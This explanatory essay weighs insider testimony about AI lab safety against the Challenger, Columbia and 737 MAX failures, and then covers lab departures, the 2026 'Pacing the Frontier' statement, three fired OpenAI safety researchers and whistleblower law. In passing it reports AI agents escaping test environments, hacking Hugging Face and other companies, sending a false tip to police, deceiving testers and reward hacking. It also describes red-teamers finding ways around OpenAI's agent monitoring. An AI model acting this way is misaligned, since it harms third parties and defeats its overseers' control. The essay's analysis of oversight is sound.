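Little of this evidence is public. The Future of Life Institute's safety index includes a long survey, with 16 questions on whistleblowing policies, but the companies answer it, not their staff. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, about 14 of roughly 30 safety researchers at OpenAI left in 2024. That high rate fits what Gao said about worried people leaving. To show that worry was the reason, we would also need to know how many other OpenAI staff left that year and whether the 14 were more worried than those who stayed.

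AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect AI workers who raise concerns, runs an anonymous survey with Coventry University that is open to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. The questions cover what concerns people might raise, what stops them from speaking up, and how their companies deal with concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report, and the results could show whether fear keeps staff quiet. They will be less useful for studying selection, because AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies and people with a grievance may be more likely to answer.

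Anonymity also makes it harder to know who is answering. To screen respondents, AIWI asks questions that only someone inside the industry should be able to answer, and it looks for suspicious patterns in how people fill in the survey. A lab surveying its own staff could avoid this problem because it knows who works there, but employees would have to trust it not to find out who said what.

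## Expert confidence and organisational failure in other industries

Outsiders know little about how large a risk the staff of AI labs think they are running, but much more about how NASA staff saw theirs. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, and a presidential commission then questioned the people who had built and managed it.

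### Challenger

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

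The flight record of solid-fuel rockets, the kind used in the shuttle's boosters, supported the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed. Feynman thought that great care might bring the failure rate slightly below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and argued that because the shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

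Some engineers were optimistic too. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure for the shuttle's main engines. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engines best, yet their estimate was about 33 times lower than Marshall's.

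The engineers spoke to Feynman after the accident, which may have made them more pessimistic, but their estimate fits the shuttle's record well. NASA lost a second shuttle in 2003, on the 113th mission, bringing the loss rate to about 1 in 57 flights. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two shuttles in 113 flights was about 31%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was less than one in a million.

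Challenger's fault was in one of its boosters, which were built in segments with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but after several flights engineers found that gas had eroded them, once to a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. Nobody understood why the erosion was worse on some flights than on others, so they could not rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

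The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. As *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises her account, anomalous behaviour "incrementally became redefined as normal". Engineers find damage the design did not allow for, study it, and conclude that the shuttle can fly with it. The flight succeeds, so they now treat that amount of damage as expected. When slightly worse damage appears, they compare it with the last case they accepted instead of with the original design. Each step can go through the proper review without any of the sincere experts involved ever having to decide to take a large risk.

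NASA's standard for the main engines changed in a similar way. The original rule limited an engine's flight time to half the time that two test engines had each run without failure, and aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Tests then found cracks after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit at that time instead of half of it. Officials also argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman acknowledged that this might be safe if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them.

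Anthropic also removed a danger threshold just as it was starting to apply, but unlike NASA it published the new rule and its reasons, so outsiders could object.

On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued in a conference call with NASA that the weather would be too cold for the seals. Their managers overruled them. According to *The Silent Safety Program*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. NASA had also reversed the burden of proof by expecting the contractor to prove that a launch would be unsafe, which engineers with incomplete data can rarely do.

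### Columbia

After the accident, NASA stopped flying for 32 months, redesigned the joint, appointed new directors at three space centres and set up a safety office at its headquarters. It then flew 87 missions without losing a shuttle. In September 2001 a senior official, William Readdy, told Congress that NASA had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. He called its record "a testament to the quality and dedication" of the managers and workforce.

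Readdy may have been right about the workforce. But even if the risk had stayed at 1 in 100 per flight, NASA would have had a 42% chance of completing all 87 safely, so the record was weak evidence that the shuttle had become much safer.

On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven. Foam from the external fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. Foam had also hit shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept this, much as it had accepted the damaged O-rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) lists old practices that had returned: too little concern about departures from expected performance, a silent safety programme, and schedule pressure. Spaceflight Now reported that Sally Ride, a former astronaut who helped investigate both accidents, heard "echoes of Challenger".

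NASA replaced many of its managers after the loss of Challenger, but failed in a similar way with Columbia. This suggests that something about the organisation, rather than bad managers, led different people to make the same mistake. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed it to NASA's culture, meaning the assumptions that employees make as they do their work.

The two accidents are an imperfect test of structure against individuals. NASA had changed its people more thoroughly than its structure. The commission had recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA created the office without that authority, and each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. The shuttle programme also lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade while its managers kept to an ambitious schedule. Vaughan largely wrote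 the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents, so she was judging the evidence for her own theory. The accidents are strong evidence that new leaders are not enough, but weaker evidence that any particular reorganisation would have saved Columbia.

OpenAI has changed its directors, its head of safety systems and several of its safety teams since 2023. If NASA is a guide, those changes matter less than whether the safety staff can now stop a release.

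### Boeing's certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on some of Boeing's own employees to check new aircraft on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays them, and their managers want the aircraft finished on time. The safety staff of AI labs are in a similar position, except that they do not also answer to a regulator.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, false readings from a single sensor led a software system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, when certification work was at its height. More than 520 people from Boeing's certification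 unit took part. Among the certifiers who answered, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had encountered it more than once. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about their dual role as Boeing employees and certifiers.

The survey also found that 97% knew how to report undue pressure. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasised this figure when Congress asked him about the 39%. Both results can be true, because an employee can know how to complain and still feel that their manager cares more about the delivery date. Outsiders who grade AI labs on their whistleblowing policies are likewise mostly measuring whether staff know how to report pressure, rather than whether they feel it.

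Respondents to the survey felt pressure, but it does not show that anyone approved a part they thought unsafe. However, AirInsight reported that the committee found several instances in which certifiers failed to give the FAA important information. Boeing engineers also asked in June 2016 whether pilots would have trouble if MCAS activated repeatedly, and their colleagues largely dismissed the concern or did not deal with it adequately.

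Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If so, Boeing followed the rules and still sold a dangerous aircraft. Some critics fear that AI labs will do the same with AI systems. But not everyone at Boeing was sincere. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

### How taking a side changes judgement

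Standards at NASA drifted over years, but experiments show that a person's judgement can shift within an hour of joining a side. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes one such experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues, who gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for coming within $5,000 of the actual $30,560, and said what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. They then tried to agree on a settlement, and both lost money for every five minutes they took.

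Some pairs learned which side they were on before they read the testimony, and others only after they had read everything and made their guesses. Both groups had identical facts, but the pairs who knew their sides from the start more often failed to settle. In earlier experiments, people with one-sided guesses had also settled less often, but they might have been difficult negotiators. Changing only when people learned their side ruled that out. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and got largely similar results.

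Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, looked for a cure, using the same case and 98 business students. The students earned money or marks for guessing the award accurately, but this did not remove the bias. In the team's earlier research, warning people about the bias had not worked either. They expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think that they were immune. What did work was asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case before they negotiated:

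| | Ordinary preparation | After listing their own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

After a series of American accounting scandals, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argued that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. For *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman asked 139 working auditors to judge five difficult, hypothetical accounting cases. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is modest, but the auditors had only read a sentence about who employed them.

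In the researchers' second experiment, 56 members of the public, rather than auditors, advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. Each then valued the company privately, with a bonus for coming close to a panel of experts' valuation of $14 million. The sellers' advisers valued it at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Advisers on a fixed fee, who gained nothing by favouring their client, were not significantly less biased than the rest. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

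People often suspect lab employees of bias because they own shares. These results suggest that selling the shares would not remove the bias, since merely working for someone was enough to cause it. They also suggest that critics who have joined a campaign against the labs are biased, because the buyers' advisers were biased too. But the stakes in these experiments were small, and the participants had little time to learn from their mistakes. A researcher who has spent years at a lab has had more chances to be proved wrong, though mostly on narrower questions than whether the company is safe.

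The remedy would be easy to try. Before a lab decides on a release, the team that wants it could write down the best reasons for waiting. Someone about to join a lab could write down how dangerous they think its work is, and reread the note a year later.

### Organisations that stayed safe

Some organisations do dangerous work under pressure for decades and rarely have a serious accident. The US Navy used to lose a submarine outside combat about once every three years. In April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a test dive with 129 people on board, and the Navy responded with a safety programme called SUBSAFE. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine at sea since then. Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified.

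SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out of the hull and to make sure that a flooding submarine can resurface. For every part that affects either of these, the builder must produce evidence that someone else can verify, such as a test record. If that evidence is missing, the Navy treats the part as unsafe, even if everyone trusts the welder who made it.

The programme also divides authority. One manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but a separate group of engineers sets the technical requirements, and the manager cannot waive them. Another office audits the work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied SUBSAFE and two other organisations that manage high risks successfully, and recommended that NASA give an independent engineering authority control over all waivers. By contrast, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise.

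In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that do dangerous work, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations because they had far fewer accidents than one would expect. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Staff in these organisations rehearse for failures, report their own mistakes, and in an emergency defer to whoever knows the problem best, whatever their rank.

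NASA's engineers cared about astronauts' lives as much as the Navy's cared about sailors', but the Navy also had rules that forced people to act on a doubt. Under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, the people who want a submarine to dive must show that it is fit to dive, so a worried engineer does not have to prove that it will sink.

It is hard to say how much of the Navy's success came from these rules, because submarine design improved in the same period. The Berkeley researchers also picked organisations that already had good records, so they could not tell how many others had the same habits and suffered accidents anyway. The United States' nuclear weapons had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but the political scientist Scott Sagan found many near misses in how they had been handled, so some of that good record was probably luck.

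### How far AI labs resemble these cases

Feynman could check the managers' estimate against nearly 2,900 rocket flights. AI labs have no such record, so nobody can check in the same way whose view at a lab is more realistic. NASA's managers were also calmer than many of its engineers, whereas at Anthropic, by Samuel Marks's account, the senior staff are more worried. A company whose leaders openly expect a serious chance of disaster has not made NASA's mistake of underestimating the risk, but its staff could still get used to a high estimate and carry on as before.

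Engineers also knew that O-rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion was a warning. Nobody has a similar specification for how a large AI model works inside, and models do odd things every day. This makes it easier for a lab to start accepting a warning sign as normal without noticing. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI correctly called reward hacking a common problem, but NASA could have said the same about eroded O-rings. However, OpenAI later treated deception in tests as a reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, rather than accepting it as normal.

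For the same reason, labs cannot copy all of SUBSAFE. Nobody knows what evidence would prove that a model is aligned. But an engineer can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, and a lab could forbid tests of dangerous agents until someone outside the testing team has made this check. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police and Mythos 5's attack on a software project both came from tests with internet access. This rule would meet part of Robinson's demand that labs learn from nuclear power and aviation. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping through a flaw that nobody knew about.

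Boeing's regulator could ground the company's aircraft but still missed the danger. AI labs face much weaker regulation, so they are more like NASA, which largely supervised its own safety. The labs' internal safety arrangements therefore matter more than Boeing's did.

Hindsight bias, which Babcock and colleagues describe as seeing the present as more predictable than it was, also affects how we judge all these cases. Suppose a shuttle flies with 200 known problems, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of destroying it. The total risk is about 1 in 100. A manager who reviews the problems one at a time will correctly find each negligible, and may never add them up. After an accident, investigators will find the fatal problem in the files and it will look like an obvious warning, although nobody could have told it apart from the other 199 beforehand. The O-ring damage was a clearer warning, because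 it kept recurring and engineers objected before the launch. The message board that OpenAI's agents set up may have been a less clear warning than the O-ring damage.

Investigators also study organisations that have had disasters. Many companies with tight schedules and quiet safety staff never have one, and investigators don't write long reports about them.

A well-founded warning can still be wrong about the cause of a later accident. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, told his superiors in the summer of 2018 that exhausted workers and a rushed schedule were endangering safety, and he advised them to halt production. After the first crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive, and less than three weeks before the second he wrote to the company's directors. But staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the production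 problems he described had contributed to either crash.

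## How much weight to give insiders who stay, leave or protest

Ed Pierson knew the factory where Boeing built the 737 MAX, so he was well placed to report that its workers were exhausted, but much less well placed to say what would make an aircraft crash. Likewise, AI lab employees' accounts of what they saw at work are usually good evidence, but the predictions they draw from it are less reliable. How far to trust either depends partly on whether they still work at the lab.

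### What different insiders know

People who still work at a lab have the most current information. They may know how last month's tests went and whether a manager backed down after a bad result. But many own shares, most of them like their colleagues and want to keep their jobs, and they can't discuss much of what they know.

OpenAI's boardroom crisis of November 2023 shows how strong these ties can be. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that staff also had a financial reason to sign, because their equity would be worth millions of dollars if OpenAI carried on as a commercial startup. Many may have sincerely thought the board was wrong, but it is also hard to refuse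 to sign a letter that nearly all your colleagues have signed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike apparently refused, and none of them worked at OpenAI six months later.

People who leave can usually speak more freely, but their knowledge soon goes out of date. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, before it had released a model that reasons at length before answering, so his first-hand knowledge of the company's tests concerns systems that are now obsolete. Some are angry with their old employer, and a dramatic exit can launch a career as a campaigner or commentator. Others give up a lot of money, which is good evidence that they are sincere. Many people leave for ordinary reasons, so the number of safety researchers who leave doesn't show how many left in protest.

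| Who is speaking | What they are best placed to report | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff who defend the lab | How recent tests and launches went | Shares, friendships, secrecy rules |
| Current staff who criticise it | The same, and what they could not get changed | They may hold back to keep their jobs |
| People who left recently | What colleagues say in private, and what happened to a warning | Grievance, a new public role |
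| People who left years ago | How the leaders treated promises and dissent at the time | Their knowledge of models and tests is out of date |

Testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is better evidence than the same claim from someone at a rival lab.

### Why silence was weak evidence

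OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. According to Vox, which broke the story in May 2024, the agreement even forbade people to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After the press coverage, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the non-disparagement clause.

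Before then, outsiders could learn very little from a former employee's silence. If 20 contented people and 20 alarmed people had all left and signed, the public would have heard no complaints, just as if all 40 had been content.

In June 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Whistleblower laws did not help much because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to stop using such agreements and to be more open about possible harms. Several OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared reprisals, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights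 like OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, and it set up an anonymous hotline for staff.

Platformer thought the signatories' charges were thin and suggested the agreements might be the reason. Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint to the New York Times, and it was small. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, but the employees were right. Later that month, the company confirmed to the newspaper that it had tested an early version in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

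Dropping the ban on criticism solved only part of the problem. Staff must still keep trade secrets, so they are often not free to reveal the details outsiders would need to check a complaint.

### What staff said in private

Anonymous interviews can get around some of these limits. For a report that the US State Department commissioned, the company Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes what some of them said. One said that their lab had a lax approach to safety because it did not want to slow down. Another feared that their lab could not contain the artificial general intelligence it expected to build soon. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab believed the lab was gaming its safety tests.

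Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, called the project a "clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. That is a good way to learn what concerns those researchers, but it can't show how many of their colleagues agree. Gladstone also didn't name the labs, so none of them could answer a specific charge. The fear about containment looks more reasonable now than it did in 2024, since models at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments in the summer of 2026.

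For now, the largest public count of worried staff comes from a petition. A survey with a known response rate at each lab would be much better evidence, but AIWI's anonymous survey of lab staff is not designed to provide that.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They came from nearly a dozen firms, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The count on the statement's website later reached 1,171, and one signatory, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, eventually put it at 1,386.

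Wang guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier labs, which looks too high. On the first day, nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff but only about 3% of OpenAI's had signed, and the total grew by just 22% after that. Wang may have been thinking only of research staff.

The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down later. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

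Dario Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its research chief, Mark Chen. So did Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google.

In July 2026, senior scientists still working at rival labs signed a statement that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Before then, someone could dismiss that claim as the complaint of people who had quit. Insiders and critics now largely agree that the pressure exists.

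The claim is also convenient for a lab, because a company that can't slow down alone has an excuse for its speed. A shared limit would also hurt the leading companies less than slowing down alone would. So the executives who signed were not really speaking against their own interests, though an engineer with no say over the company's pace had less to gain.

The signatories of the joint statement did not accuse their employers of negligence or write that any lab had skipped a test, broken a promise or ignored a warning. Someone who thought their own lab was a model of good practice could have signed it. Some signatories came closer to criticism in the personal comments they added. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with the pace of development, but he did not say that OpenAI was making too little effort.

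### The three researchers OpenAI fired

Wang coined the term "pacing" for this kind of slowdown, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). About two months after the statement appeared, OpenAI fired her and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak.

All three had spoken openly. On 10 September Balesni wrote on X that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

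They were especially worried about losing the ability to read models' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff read it to catch misbehaviour. Some new designs could make models more capable but reveal less of this reasoning. In August Balesni helped write a proposal that companies should agree to avoid such designs. He said he shared it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he had permission to do so and included no company secrets. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, which Greenblatt also worked on.

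On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique of this kind, and OpenAI looked for the source. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, says that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. It says OpenAI fired all three a week later in simultaneous meetings.

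OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that they had done so more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It had not approved the use of Signal, but said this was not the only reason for the firings. In a statement that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints in full, the company denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It mentioned a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but did not explain it.

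The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. The three also wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

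The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI had tolerated loud criticism from all three, and hundreds of other employees who signed the July statement kept their jobs. Disappearing messages also destroy the record that might have cleared the researchers or proved the company's case. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* accepts that a company can have legal and ethical reasons not to explain a dismissal publicly. But those reasons don't explain nearly as well why OpenAI would not tell the researchers in writing what they had done.

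The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. So far it has not, and METR published the results of a joint project with the company on 22 October. But Korbak says former colleagues tell him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. If so, silence at OpenAI is again weak evidence that staff are content, this time because they don't know what they are allowed to say. The researchers asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Written rules would also protect OpenAI's secrets, because staff would know what they must not share.

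### Whether safety staff should stay

These researchers' work before their dismissal is a strong argument for staying. Korbak could help outside investigators understand the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni could discuss his proposal with a board member, which neither could have done as an outsider. Someone who resigns gives up this influence, and the company may replace them with someone who worries less. Many of the staff who confided in Gladstone weighed the same loss when considering whether to speak out.

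The best argument for leaving is that employees who stay to keep their influence may never use it. There will always be a more important decision ahead, so an employee can let this launch pass to have a say in the next one. Meanwhile, their presence reassures outsiders, and their work may help the company sell more capable models. Resigning can also achieve things that staying can't. Jacob Coxon drew lawmakers' attention by quitting, which he could hardly have done while still employed.

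Public resignations probably lose their effect with repetition. David Robinson opened his essay by conceding that resigning from OpenAI had become "something of a cliché", Mint reports. Leaving one at a time may be the weakest form of protest. Kokotajlo described the many safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 as people "individually giving up", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Two of them, Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, went to work at Anthropic, a rival lab.

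The case for staying at a lab depends largely on the job. A researcher whose test results have changed a launch in the past year has a good reason to stay, but that reason doesn't apply to someone who mainly makes models more capable. Anyone who stays could decide in advance what would make them leave, such as a launch after a failed alignment test, and tell a friend. Otherwise they may get used to each new compromise, as NASA's engineers got used to eroded O-rings. Managers are also more likely to listen to an employee who would really leave.

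### Evidence that needs less trust

Outsiders can learn a good deal about the labs without judging any employee's character. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they don't have to rely on the companies to say what was left out.

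In the joint project at OpenAI, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several ways around it and discovered that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by practising tasks. As a result, the company now monitors every such run for its most capable models, though it redacted some of what METR published.

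In October Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", with office space and internal tools, Hindustan Times reports. The agreement excludes some subjects, including model architecture, because Anthropic thinks those details are likely to leak. But the three OpenAI researchers were worried about architecture, since a new design can hide a model's reasoning. An evaluator who can't ask about a design may notice the problem only when the reasoning has become hard to read. The companies also give this access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

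A lab can also publish its own staff's doubts. Anthropic came close when it released two employees' review of its sabotage report.

The public has probably learned more from reports of accidents than from insiders' praise or protest. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Because the victim reported it, no employee had to take a risk to make it public. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

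Victims can't report harms they don't notice, so finding out about those harms depends on what labs look for and choose to disclose. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a voluntary reporting system. A draft House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require the largest developers to report critical incidents to federal regulators and undergo outside audits twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The draft would also override some state AI laws for three years.

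### Whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws protect people who report what outside testers miss. California's SB-53 protects warnings about "catastrophic" risks, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing such risks. The breach of Hugging Face caused far less harm than that, so if an OpenAI engineer had warned the state about the agents in June, the engineer would have needed to argue that something far worse could follow to be protected.

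The European Union's AI Act extends its general whistleblower rules to people who report violations of the Act. Those rules help someone who sees a company break the law, but not someone who fears a danger that the law doesn't cover. Outsiders can't easily judge how well either law works, because a confidential report may lead to a fix that the public never hears about.

A US bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if it broke no law. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

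Retaliation would still be hard to prove under such a law. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in a case like hers. But a right to sue would at least let a court examine evidence that the public can't see, in her case or the three researchers'.

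Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. He chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but a different committee has jurisdiction over the bill and had taken no action by June 2026. That month he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September he tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The original bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If neither version passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Senate and House that Democrats will control.
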